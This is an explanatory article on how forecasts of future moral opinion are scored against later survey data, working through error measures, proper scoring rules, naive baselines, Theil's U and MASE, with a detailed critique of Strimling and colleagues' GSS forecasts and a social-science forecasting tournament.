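# Scoring predicted moral positions against observed later positions

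## What a moral forecast is scored on

A moral forecast predicts the moral position that a person or population will hold at a later date, meaning the answer they will give to a moral question. For populations, researchers usually record this position as the share of people choosing each answer. Researchers can check such forecasts against repeated surveys. The main one in the United States is the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked adults since 1972 about abortion, same-sex relations, the death penalty and many other topics.

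Social scientists compare moral forecasts with later opinion to test theories of why moral opinion changes. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals and values, want to know how well anyone can predict people's future moral answers, because a system fitted to today's answers may be a poor fit for the answers people give in twenty years. Both groups must choose a scoring method, and the choice can affect which forecaster ranks highest.

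### The parts of a test

In an invented survey, 60% of respondents in 2020 say it is acceptable for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient die. A forecaster who has seen the results only up to 2020 predicts 64% for 2024. In the 2024 survey, 58% approve. The test now has a question, a cutoff date, a forecast and a later observation. It still needs a score, which turns the six-point gap into a measure of error, and a baseline, which is a simple alternative forecast whose error can be compared with the forecaster's.

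The cleanest procedure is to publish the forecast and wait for the later data. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) did this in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, recording predictions for 102 moral opinions before the GSS released its next wave of data. Most researchers instead run a holdout test, in which they give the forecaster only data from before a cutoff date and score the forecast on data from after it. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* describes the general method, which is to withhold part of the sample while building the model and then predict the withheld part.

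Withholding later data is much harder with a language model than with an equation fitted to old percentages, because the later survey, or news about it, may be in the model's training text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a developer's reported training cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. They told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the date of a presidential meeting on 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. One test in Ghenis (2026), *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, has about that long a gap, since it uses the same model family to predict GSS answers that interviewers began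 collecting in April 2024.

Another common check compares a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that training data cover recent periods more densely and that a model's knowledge grows stale after the cutoff, so some drop in accuracy would appear even without a leak.

The observed shares also contain error. If the invented survey reaches a simple random sample of 1,000 people each time, each share has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two surveys has one of about 2.2, so the fall from 60% to 58% could be chance. Changes in survey method can introduce larger errors. Strimling and colleagues had to score their forecasts on a wave that moved from in-person interviews to a web survey with mailed invitations because of the pandemic, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent forecast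 error in that wave is probably due to a change in who answered.

Even a perfect observation of later opinion can only test whether a forecast was accurate. Someone who correctly predicted growing support for a persecution would earn an excellent score, but that would not make the persecution any better. The forecaster in the invented case may believe that approval of assisted dying ought to rise. The fall to 58% counts against the forecast but not against that belief. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) make a similar reservation about their measure of how far a prompt moves a language model's answers toward those of survey respondents in a given country. They call large movements "strong" but take no position on whether such movement is desirable. Treating later opinion as morally better requires a separate argument,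 perhaps that people had learned or reflected more by then.

### Absolute error and squared error

The absolute error is the distance between forecast and observation, regardless of direction: |64 − 58| = 6 percentage points. The squared error is 6² = 36. For n forecasts x₁, …, xₙ and observations y₁, …, yₙ, researchers average one or the other:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

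MAE is the mean absolute error, and MSE is the mean squared error. Many researchers take the square root of the MSE to express the error in percentage points.

A forecaster who does better on one of the two averages can do worse on the other. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the assisted-dying share for three successive surveys. Anna misses by 4 points every time. Ben hits the first two exactly and misses the third by 9. Ben has the lower MAE (3 against 4), but Anna has the lower MSE (16 against 27), because squaring makes Ben's one large miss count for more than Anna's three smaller ones.

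The choice also changes what a forecaster should report. Suppose that in 2020 a court is about to rule on assisted dying. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the court upholds the ban and approval falls to 58%, and a 40% chance that it strikes the ban down and approval rises to 73%. The median of these beliefs is 58, and the mean is 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 73 = 64.

| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
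|---|---|---|
| 58 (median) | 6.0 | 90 |
| 64 (mean) | 7.2 | 54 |

Given the same beliefs about the world, a forecaster should say 58 if they expect the judge to use MAE and 64 if they expect MSE.

In general, expected absolute error is smallest when the forecaster reports the median of their beliefs about the future share Y, and expected squared error is smallest when they report the mean. If a report is below the median, more than half of the probability lies above it. Raising the report slightly therefore reduces the absolute error with a probability of more than one half and increases it by about the same amount otherwise, so the expected error falls until the report reaches the median. For squared error, let μ be the mean of the forecaster's beliefs about Y. The expected squared error of a report x is (x − μ)² plus the variance of Y. The report doesn't affect the variance, so the expected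 error is smallest at x = μ.

A simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a score can mislead when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. A "statistician" who knows the process behind a volatile asset price reports its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. An equally well-informed forecaster who reports the median instead beats the pessimist, with an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the score in advance or asking for a named quantity, such as the mean, and using a score that fits it.

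*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a milder case in forecasts of waiting times. The forecaster with the lowest squared error ranks second on absolute error when the forecasts are means, but first when they are medians.

None of this matters if the forecaster's beliefs are symmetric, because the mean and median are then the same. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* also stresses this condition. Symmetry is probably a fair approximation for a slow-moving opinion over two years. It is a poor approximation when a court ruling is pending, or when a share is already close to 0% or 100% and can move far in only one direction.

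### Two things called a distribution

A single number leaves out most of what the forecaster in the court example believes. Asking for a distribution would capture more, but researchers use "distribution" to mean two different things.

An opinion distribution is the share of people who give each answer to a question, here 58% approving and 42% not. Wedgwood and colleagues compute it from the World Values Survey, a cross-national survey of beliefs, as the weighted share of respondents who chose each option, excluding those who gave no substantive answer.

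A forecast distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty by assigning probabilities to possible values of a future share, such as 0.6 to 58% and 0.4 to 73%. A population can be evenly split on a question while a forecaster is almost certain that the split will last. It can also be nearly unanimous today but hard to predict ten years out.

A language model that returns "64% approve, 36% disapprove" has predicted an opinion distribution without stating how confident it is in that prediction. A researcher can measure the prediction's distance from the observed shares, or first condense the answers to many questions into a value vector (a list of numbers, one per value dimension) and compare vectors. Judging stated confidence requires a score for probabilities. An opinion distribution is also a probability distribution only when the task is to predict the answer of a single respondent drawn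 at random, since a 64% share of approvers is then also a 64% probability that this person approves.

### Scores for probabilities

Let the event be "approval in 2024 is above 60%". The forecaster's honest probability is 0.4, the chance that the court strikes down the ban. The Brier score for an event with two outcomes is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Reporting 0.4 gives the lowest expected score, 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Reporting 0.5 raises this to 0.25, and reporting 0 raises it to 0.40.

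A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define S(P, Q) as the expected penalty for a forecaster who reports P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. They credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

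Replacing the square with an absolute value removes the incentive to report honestly. Under |p − y|, an honest report of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while a report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.40, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty that approval will not pass 60%. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the general result that under absolute loss the best report is 1 whenever the true probability is above one half, and 0 whenever it is below. Absolute error suits a predicted share when the forecaster reports a median, but it pushes the forecaster toward false certainty when the report is a probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find a similar fault in the linear score, which is proportional to the probability placed on whatever happened.

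Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the true chance of a ten-point fall in approval is 5%, and one forecaster always puts it at 0.1% while another always puts it at 20%. The first does better on the Brier score because 0.1% is closer to 5%. The second does better on the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, because it very heavily penalizes the first forecaster's near-certainty when a fall occurs. Which forecaster is better depends on how serious it is to be nearly certain and wrong.

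### The forecast to beat

Whether an error of six points is large depends on how much opinion usually moves, which researchers gauge with naive forecasts. The persistence forecast is simply the last observed value, which is 60% in the invented case. The trend forecast extends the past direction and speed of change. Strimling and colleagues compute their trend forecast on the logit scale, where a share y becomes log(y/(1 − y)), so that no extrapolation can pass 0% or 100%. If approval of assisted dying rose from 52% in 2012 to 60% in 2020, its logit rose by about 0.33 in eight years. Adding half that rise for the four years to 2024 gives a forecast of 63.8%.

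A skill score puts a forecast and a baseline together. For any error whose best possible value is zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Persistence missed the invented result by 2 points, so the 64% forecast's skill relative to persistence is 1 − 6/2 = −2 on absolute error and 1 − 36/4 = −8 on squared error. Its skill relative to the trend forecast is about zero, so how good the forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline.

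Moral opinions change slowly, so a forecast can have a small error and still be no better than assuming that opinions will stay the same. Strimling and colleagues tested how well that assumption, called persistence, would have predicted the 2018 answers for 63 moral opinions in the GSS. Starting from the 2016 answers, its MSE was 8.6, a typical miss of about 2.9 points. Starting from 2010, the MSE was 44.9, a typical miss of about 6.7 points.

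The trend forecast had an MSE of 6.5 over the two years and 27.8 over the eight. Its skill against persistence was about 0.24 over two years and 0.38 over eight, so it improved on persistence more over the longer span, even though its errors there were larger. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since some things are easier to predict than others.

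The baseline can be a simple lookup rather than a forecast over time. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four language models on individual GSS respondents' answers from the same period. On questions with ordered answers, the models' MAE was between 0.56 and 0.72. Those figures are hard to interpret without the baseline, a lookup by demographic group, which had an MAE of 0.54.

Related measures include the comparison with persistence in the score itself. Theil's U divides a forecast's root mean squared error by that of persistence. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the average size of the one-step changes in the past data.

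Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, and point forecasts run into a similar problem. In the court example, a judge might compute skill on squared error for this one question, with persistence as the baseline. The judge would then divide the forecast's squared error by 4 if approval ends at 58%, but by 169 if it ends at 73%, where even a large miss hardly matters. The forecaster's best report is therefore about 58.2%, although the mean of the forecaster's beliefs is still 64%.

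Averaging the errors over many questions before dividing reduces the incentive to hedge. For the Brier skill score, Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Moral questions are often not independent. Views on abortion, premarital sex and same-sex relations can shift together, so a test of sixty moral questions may include far fewer than sixty independent forecasts.

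## Forecasts from moral arguments: squared error and Theil's U

Strimling and colleagues compared the persistence and trend forecasts with a third, which they derived from their moral argument theory. According to this theory, people occasionally change their minds after hearing an argument, and some kinds of argument persuade more people than others. Liberals and conservatives both care about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while appeals to authority, loyalty or purity mostly move conservatives. Opinions that are easy to defend on grounds of harm, fairness or liberty should therefore gain support over time, and those easiest to defend should gain it fastest.

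This can work even if conservatives don't prefer such arguments. In the model in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), a liberal who hears an argument for the better-defended opinion switches to it with probability s, but a liberal who hears an argument for the other side switches away with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the better-defended opinion's advantage. Conservatives switch with probability s in either direction. Let l and k be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion, q the share of liberals in the population, and d the chance of hearing an argument. The conservative share changes by d·s·q·(l − k) at each step. Once liberals have moved ahead, conservatives follow because they hear that side more often.

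### How the researchers measured argument advantage

A forecast based on this theory requires a measure of how easy each opinion is to defend. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues obtained this measure for 98 GSS questions in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021). They surveyed 568 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first answered a question, such as whether they favored the death penalty for murder. They then saw a short list of generic arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and ticked those that applied to their own answer, followed by those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. About 110 people judged each question.

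For each argument, the researchers take the share of participants who tick it in support of an opinion and subtract the share who tick it in support of the opposite opinion. The argument advantage is the average of these gaps over the arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Suppose that 80% of participants tick a liberty argument for allowing assisted dying and 10% tick it for forbidding assisted dying. The gap is then 0.7. If the gaps for fairness, harm and violence are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, the argument advantage of allowing assisted dying is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.3. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the opposite opinion is easier to defend.

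The measure would be poor if people just chose flattering arguments for their own side. Vartanova and colleagues checked this with a coefficient that equals 1 when two groups give identical ratings. It was 0.93 between liberals and conservatives, compared with about 0.94 expected for random splits of the same participants. Between people who held an opinion and people who rejected it, it was 0.82, compared with an expected 0.85. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty, for example, apparently have much the same idea of how each side argues.

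### From argument advantage to a forecast

All three forecasts come from one equation for the share y of people who hold an opinion:

logit(yₜ) = logit(yₜ₋₁) + c + εₜ

The constant c is a steady drift, and ε is a random change with a mean of zero. The forecasts start from the same last observation and differ only in the drift.

- The persistence forecast sets c to zero.
- The trend forecast estimates c from the opinion's own history. If the surveys are evenly spaced, the least-squares estimate is just the average past change per step.
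- The argument forecast sets c = α + β × AA, where AA is the argument advantage. The researchers estimate α and β by fitting a straight line to the past trends of all the opinions together.

In the retrospective test, α was about 0.01 and β about 0.23. With an argument advantage of 0.3, the drift per step is 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.079 logits, which would raise approval of assisted dying from 60% to 61.9%.

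The argument forecast therefore depends on past trends. It replaces each opinion's own trend, which may rest on a handful of noisy surveys, with a value from a line fitted to dozens of opinions. Strimling and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it probably is one. But if the argument forecast beats the trend forecast, there are two possible explanations. Arguments may drive opinion, as the theory holds, or pooling many noisy trends may improve forecasts regardless of the variable used to pool them. A fourth rival forecast that pulled every opinion's trend toward the overall average would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't include one.

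### Predicting 2018 from earlier surveys

The retrospective test covers the 63 opinions that had argument scores and appeared in the 2018 GSS. The researchers made forecasts for 2018 from four starting years, using only GSS data up to each starting year to estimate the trends, α and β. The mean squared errors, in squared percentage points, were as follows.

| Starting year | Argument | Trend | Persistence |
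|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

Over eight years, the argument forecasts had less than half the squared error of persistence and clearly beat the trend forecasts. Over two years, they did about as well as the trend forecasts. The four rows share the same 63 opinions and the same 2018 answers, so they aren't independent tests.

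The researchers give 95% bootstrap intervals for the differences. To imitate repeated surveys, they used resampling to produce 500 plausible sets of 2018 results, rescored every method on each set, and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The trend forecasts' MSE minus the argument forecasts' MSE was 7.9 points for forecasts from 2010 (interval 4.3 to 11.1), 2.7 from 2012 (0.1 to 5.2), 2.8 from 2014 (1.1 to 4.3) and 0.0 from 2016 (−0.8 to 0.7).

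These intervals are fairly narrow because both methods face the same noisy observation. For forecasts x and z of an observed share y, the difference in squared error is

(x − y)² − (z − y)² = (x − z)(x + z − 2y).

If the two forecasts are close together, x − z is small, and noise in y hardly affects the comparison.

The intervals show how much the result might change with a different sample of Americans, but not with a different set of moral questions. To estimate the latter, the researchers would have to resample the questions, as Strimling and colleagues did in their 2025 study. Those intervals would probably be wider here, because a few questions account for much of the squared error.

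Sampling error also limits how low the expected MSE can be. A forecaster who knew the true share exactly would still have an expected squared error equal to the variance of the survey's sampling error, which is 2.4 squared points in the invented survey of 1,000 people. A persistence forecast compares two surveys, so its expected squared error would be about 4.8 even if nobody had changed their mind. The argument forecast starts from the same earlier survey, so its expected squared error includes roughly the same 4.8 from sampling.

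This may explain most of why the gap shrinks at short horizons. The argument forecasts' MSE was 44% of persistence's over eight years and 74% over two. Subtracting 4.8 from every MSE changes these ratios to 38% and 42%. The calculation is rough because the real sampling error of the GSS varies from question to question, but it suggests that the argument forecasts may have been nearly as good relative to persistence over two years as over eight, and that survey noise obscured this.

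### Argument scores from after the target date

The eight-year result has a weakness that the intervals don't reflect. Vartanova and colleagues don't date their fieldwork, but they cite a GSS data file, released in 2019, that runs through 2018. They probably collected the ratings after the 2018 survey that the forecasts were supposed to predict. If so, a "forecast from 2010" uses opinion data from 2010 and earlier but argument scores from about a decade later.

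This matters if argument scores respond to opinion change. By 2019 Americans had spent years hearing that bans on same-sex marriage were unfair. If that experience made participants more likely to tick a fairness argument, part of the score results from the change it is supposed to predict, an advantage the trend forecast did not have.

The close agreement between supporters and opponents suggests that a person's own opinion has little effect on how they rate the arguments. But all the participants had lived through the same public debate, so their agreement can't show what people would have ticked in 2010. In 2025, Strimling and colleagues wrote that nobody had directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time. They cited steady US opinion trends as indirect support, since stable advantages would produce such trends, but other steady causes would produce them too.

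So the retrospective test is only partly a holdout test. It shows that argument scores fit the opinion changes up to 2018 well, but it's weaker evidence that someone could have made these forecasts in 2010.

### Two statistics called Theil's U

Theil's U, named after the Dutch economist Henri Theil, puts errors in eight-year and two-year forecasts on a common scale. Two different statistics share the name. In *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, a help page for statistical software, Signorell traces both to Theil's books of 1958 and 1966, which use the same symbol for them.

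For forecasts x and observations y, the 1958 version is

U₁ = √(mean of (x − y)²) / (√(mean of x²) + √(mean of y²)).

It lies between 0 and 1, and 0 is a perfect score. The 1966 version uses predicted changes P and observed changes A:

U₂ = √(Σ(P − A)² / ΣA²).

A forecast of no change has P = 0 throughout, so its U₂ is 1. Since P and A are measured from the same last observation, P − A is the ordinary forecast error. U₂ is therefore the comparison with persistence described earlier. From here on, "Theil's U" means U₂. The skill score on squared error is 1 − U².

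Theil was already judging forecasts this way before the second book. In *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, Theil (1960) compared the Dutch planning bureau's economic forecasts with two naive methods, one that predicted no change and one that repeated last year's change. To measure the harm done by bad forecasts, he set the loss from a perfect forecast at zero and the loss from a no-change forecast at one.

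The 1958 version would be a bad choice for moral opinions. If a survey finds 90% support and the forecast was 92%, U₁ is 2/182, or about 0.01. If the researcher records opposition instead, the shares are 10% and 8%, and U₁ is 2/18, or about 0.11. The score is about ten times worse for the same forecast and the same error. Applying U₁ to changes doesn't solve the problem, because any no-change forecast then gets the worst possible score of 1, however little opinion moves.

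The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which U₁ and U₂ rank two sets of forecasts differently. The observed series alternates between −1 and 1. One set of forecasts is zero in every period but the last, and the other is always three times the true value. The mostly zero forecasts have the smaller error in every period and the better (lower) U₂, at about 0.5 against 1.0. The exaggerated forecasts have the better U₁, at 0.50 against 0.96. The Economics Network and Signorell both recommend U₂.

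For 2010 to 2018, U is √(19.9/44.9) = 0.67 for the argument forecasts and √(27.8/44.9) = 0.79 for the trend forecasts. For 2016 to 2018, the values are 0.86 and 0.87. These values come from pooling the squared errors of all the opinions before dividing. Calculating U separately for each opinion would be a mistake because the denominator is close to zero wherever opinion barely moved.

### The registered test

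For the real forecast, Strimling and colleagues extended the method to 102 opinions, using existing argument scores for 75 and collecting new ratings for the other 27. Their main criterion for success, chosen in advance, was that the argument forecasts have a lower MSE than persistence. They also predicted that any difference between the argument and trend forecasts would probably be too small to detect over two years, but they expected to see one from 2022 onward.

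The pandemic delayed the survey, so the researchers extended the forecast period to match, making each predicted change 50% larger in logits. The published forecasts also include a small correction to the estimates of α and β. The 2021 survey included 60 of the 102 opinions.

The MSE was 29.7 for both the argument forecasts and the trend forecasts, and 32.7 for persistence. The argument forecasts beat persistence by 2.9 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.7, so they met the registered criterion. The argument and trend forecasts differed by 0.0, with an interval of −0.8 to 0.9, and both had a U of 0.95.

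This is decent evidence that moral opinion moves in a partly predictable direction, but it gives no reason to prefer argument scores to old percentages, since extending past trends did equally well. The tie isn't strong evidence against the theory either, because the retrospective test had also produced a tie over two years and the researchers had expected another.

The more surprising result is how badly all three methods did. Persistence had a larger error over these three years (32.7) than over the four years from 2014 to 2018 (22.9). Sampling error can't account for much of this. NORC, the research organization at the University of Chicago that runs the survey, collected 4,032 responses in 2021 and asked about two-thirds of respondents most core questions. With around 2,700 answers to a question, simple random sampling would add only about one squared point to the error. Even if the survey's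 complex design doubled or tripled that, most of the error must come from something else. The main candidates are the new survey method and the events of 2020 and early 2021.

### The change of survey method

The move to a web survey brought a lower response rate. NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021) also lists reworded questions and a different rule for choosing respondents within a household.

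Interviewers had always been able to record "don't know", but the web form did not display that option for opinion questions. This matters for the scores because Strimling and colleagues score the share among people who take a side, leaving out neutral answers. Someone who would have told an interviewer "don't know" may have picked a side on the web, and so been counted in a percentage that would have excluded them in earlier surveys.

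Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells (2023), in *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey*, looked for signs that people who didn't respond held different views. They compared 2,216 people who completed the survey on the day the invitation arrived with 200 who took at least 30 days, assuming that slow respondents resemble people who never respond. They found insufficient evidence of a substantial rise in bias. This is mildly reassuring, but 200 people is a small group, and the comparison doesn't test whether the same person would answer differently on a web form. NORC warns that changes since earlier waves may reflect the new method, a real change in opinion, or both.

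The new method's effect on the ranking depends on which way it moved the answers. If it pushed them up on some questions and down on others, with no relation to the forecasts, it added about the same amount to every method's MSE and moved U closer to 1. For example, adding 15 squared points to both MSEs in the 2014 row would raise the argument forecasts' U from 0.82 to 0.90. If web respondents gave more liberal answers on all questions, the new method would have made any forecast of liberal change look more accurate relative to persistence. We can't tell from the published scores which of these happened.

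### Fourteen items dropped after the fact

The researchers suspected that the protests after the police killing of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 had moved opinion suddenly. They sorted the 60 items into narrow themes and found especially large errors in four: free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, free speech for racists, society's treatment of African Americans, and police violence. Without the 14 items in these themes, the MSE falls to 15.7 for the argument forecasts, 18.3 for the trend forecasts and 21.3 for persistence. The argument forecasts then beat the trend forecasts by 2.5 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 3.5.

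Strimling and colleagues state that this analysis was not preregistered. Their reason for it is sensible, since the theory concerns slow change and does not try to predict riots. They also kept the item with the largest persistence error of those remaining, spanking children, where opinion moved by more than 11 points, so they did not simply remove the worst misses.

Excluding the 14 items helps the argument forecasts most. Calculated from the published averages, the MSE on these items was about 76 for the argument forecasts, worse than the 67 for the trend forecasts and the 70 for persistence, which assumes no change. The items make up less than a quarter of the test but account for about 59% of the argument forecasts' total squared error.

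The bootstrap interval is calculated as if the researchers had picked the 46 remaining items in advance, but they picked them after seeing where the errors were. Someone forecasting public opinion can't know which questions the next crisis will affect, so the figures for all 60 items are a better guide to how the method would perform in use. The figures for the 46 items are more relevant to the theory, but they are best treated as a hypothesis to test in the next survey.

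### Direction and explained variance

The argument forecasts do better on two other measures even with all 60 items included. The researchers added both measures after the fact. The direction hit rate is the share of items on which a forecast got the direction of change right. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation in observed changes that the predicted changes account for.

| Measure | Argument, 60 items | Trend, 60 items | Argument, 46 items | Trend, 46 items |
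|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 29.7 | 29.7 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Theil's U | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Direction hit rate | 68% | 60% | 76% | 61% |
| Explained variance | 13% | 11% | 39% | 15% |

Two methods can have the same squared error but different hit rates on direction. Squared error depends mostly on the few items that moved a lot, while the hit rate counts every item equally, so getting the direction of a one-point change right counts as much as getting the direction of an eleven-point change right.

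The argument forecasts got 41 directions right and the trend forecasts got 36, a difference of only five items. The paper gives no interval for this difference, but it is weak evidence even in the best case. That case is one where exactly one method was right on just five items, and it was the argument forecast every time. If the methods were equally good, so that either was equally likely to be the one that was right, a split that lopsided in either direction would still occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If they split on more items, the evidence is weaker. After the exclusion, the count is 35 against 28, which could be stronger evidence, but only if the methods rarely disagreed otherwise. This comparison also depends on items chosen afterward. On the 14 dropped items, the argument forecasts got 6 directions right and the trend forecasts got 8.

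Sampling error makes direction hard to score when changes are small. If true support rises by one point and the difference between two surveys has a standard error of 2.2 points, the surveys will show a rise only about two times in three, so even a perfect forecaster would be scored wrong on about a third of such items.

The researchers compare the hit rates with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is probably too easy a baseline. In *The triumph of secular individualism*, the Institute for Futures Studies' press release for the study, Strimling says that almost all moral issues are moving in the liberal direction. If so, a forecaster could do well by predicting a liberal shift on every item, without measuring any arguments. The paper doesn't report how that rule would have scored.

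The explained-variance figures are presumably squared correlations, because the two methods have identical MSEs on the 60 items but different percentages of variance explained. A correlation ignores scale, so a forecaster who doubled every predicted change would keep the same R² while the squared errors changed, perhaps by a lot. On the 46 items the argument forecasts explain 39% of the variance, but their skill against persistence on squared error is only 1 − 15.7/21.3 = 26%. The predicted changes evidently had roughly the right pattern across items but were off in overall size or level. The correlation is arguably more relevant for testing a theory of which opinions move faster than others, while the squared error is more relevant for anyone who needs the actual percentage.

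These choices affected how the result was presented to the public. In the press release, Strimling says the model did "considerably better than all known methods", which is hard to reconcile with a tie on the registered measure. A later Swedish policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, for officials and marketers, omits the tie and reports that the model got 68% of directions right, or 76% without the event-linked questions, compared with 60% and 61% for trends.

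### Scoring the forecasts on later surveys

The obvious next step is to score the same forecasts on the 2022 and 2024 surveys, since the researchers expected the argument and trend forecasts to diverge by then. The data are public, and the paper gives forecasts for every second year to 2030. Neither the team nor anyone else seems to have published this comparison.

A rescoring would have to deal with another change in survey method. NORC's *What's New in 2024* says that both waves combined face-to-face interviews, web forms and some telephone calls, and it repeats the warning about comparisons with earlier years. But interviews are at least part of the survey again, and over four or six years the real movement in opinion should be larger relative to the noise.

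In a 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues tested the theory another way. They estimated how opinion had changed on 33 moral issues across up to 94 societies, then collected new argument ratings in Greece and the United States. Argument advantage correlated with the rate of change at 0.63. The theory failed most clearly on equal rights for immigrants, which had one of the largest argument advantages but lost support. Because the ratings were collected after the changes, the study tests how well the theory explains change, not how well it forecasts it. For the 25 issues with enough data, change in the earlier period correlated with change in the later period at 0.66, so there is again little sign that argument scores do better than past trends.

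## Social scientists' forecasts of bias and polarization: MASE

Strimling and colleagues could average their squared errors directly because every forecast was a percentage. Forecasts in different units need a common scale first. For this reason, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in the two open tournaments reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*.

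### The tournaments

In the first tournament, 86 teams received US data from January 2017 to March 2020 and predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams received data up to September 2020 and predicted November 2020 to April 2021. Teams could use any method and forecast as many of the 12 series as they liked. The organizers registered all the forecasts publicly, so these were real predictions rather than a holdout test.

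Six of the series measure racial or gender bias. The data come from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of their attitudes. For explicit racial bias, people rate how warmly they feel toward white Americans and toward Black or Asian Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. For implicit bias, the score depends on how quickly people sort words and faces when, for example, one group shares a response key with good words. The two gender series measure how strongly people associate men with careers and women with family.

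Three of the other six series are support for Democrats, support for Republicans and political polarization (the gap between the two parties' approval of the president). The remaining three are life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which were estimated from Twitter posts.

None of these series quite measures a moral position. Explicit racial bias comes closest, but someone who reports warmer feelings toward one group may still think the preference is wrong. The implicit tests are even less direct because they measure reaction times. The gender series measure a stereotype about who has a career, not a view about who should have one. Party support and polarization are political, and life satisfaction isn't a moral attitude. The tournaments therefore give only indirect evidence about moral forecasting, but they are a good test of how to score forecasts on different scales.

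### A denominator from the past

For past observations Y₁, …, Yₙ and forecasts x₁, …, xₕ of later observations y₁, …, yₕ,

MASE = [(1/h) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|] / [(1/(n − 1)) Σ |Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁|],

where the second sum runs from t = 2 to n. The numerator is the forecast's MAE. The denominator is the MAE that one-step persistence forecasts would have had on the past data, which the Collaborative calls the in-sample random walk. Both parts are in the units of the series, so the units cancel, and a researcher can average the scores for polarization (in percentage points) and implicit bias (in fractions of a point).

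Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE because the alternatives often failed on ordinary data. One older approach divides each error by the persistence forecast's error at the same date. If the series didn't change, the persistence error is zero and the result is infinite or undefined. The denominator of MASE is zero only if the series never changed in the past.

A drawback of MASE is that a score of 1 does not mean a forecast was as good as persistence. Suppose that five successive surveys find 60%, 62%, 61%, 63% and 64% support for some opinion. A forecaster predicts 65% for a survey several years later, which finds 68%. The past changes were 2, 1, 2 and 1 points, an average of 1.5. The forecaster missed by 3 points, so the MASE is 3/1.5 = 2.0. Persistence would have predicted 64% and missed by 4 points, for a MASE of 2.7. The forecaster's error was therefore only 0.75 times that of persistence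 at the same horizon, even though a MASE of 2.0 looks twice as bad as a naive forecast.

The problem grows with the forecast horizon. If a series takes independent, normally distributed steps, its average absolute change over k steps is √k times its average change over one step. The first tournament's forecasts covered 2 to 13 months after the last data point, so persistence would have an expected MASE of about 2.7 on such a series, even without a pandemic or other shock. The second tournament's forecasts covered 2 to 7 months, which would give about 2.1. These figures are rough guides, since a series that keeps returning to a stable average drifts less.

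Theil's U avoids this difficulty because its denominator is the error of the persistence forecast over the forecast period. However, it does not show whether that period was unusual compared with the past.

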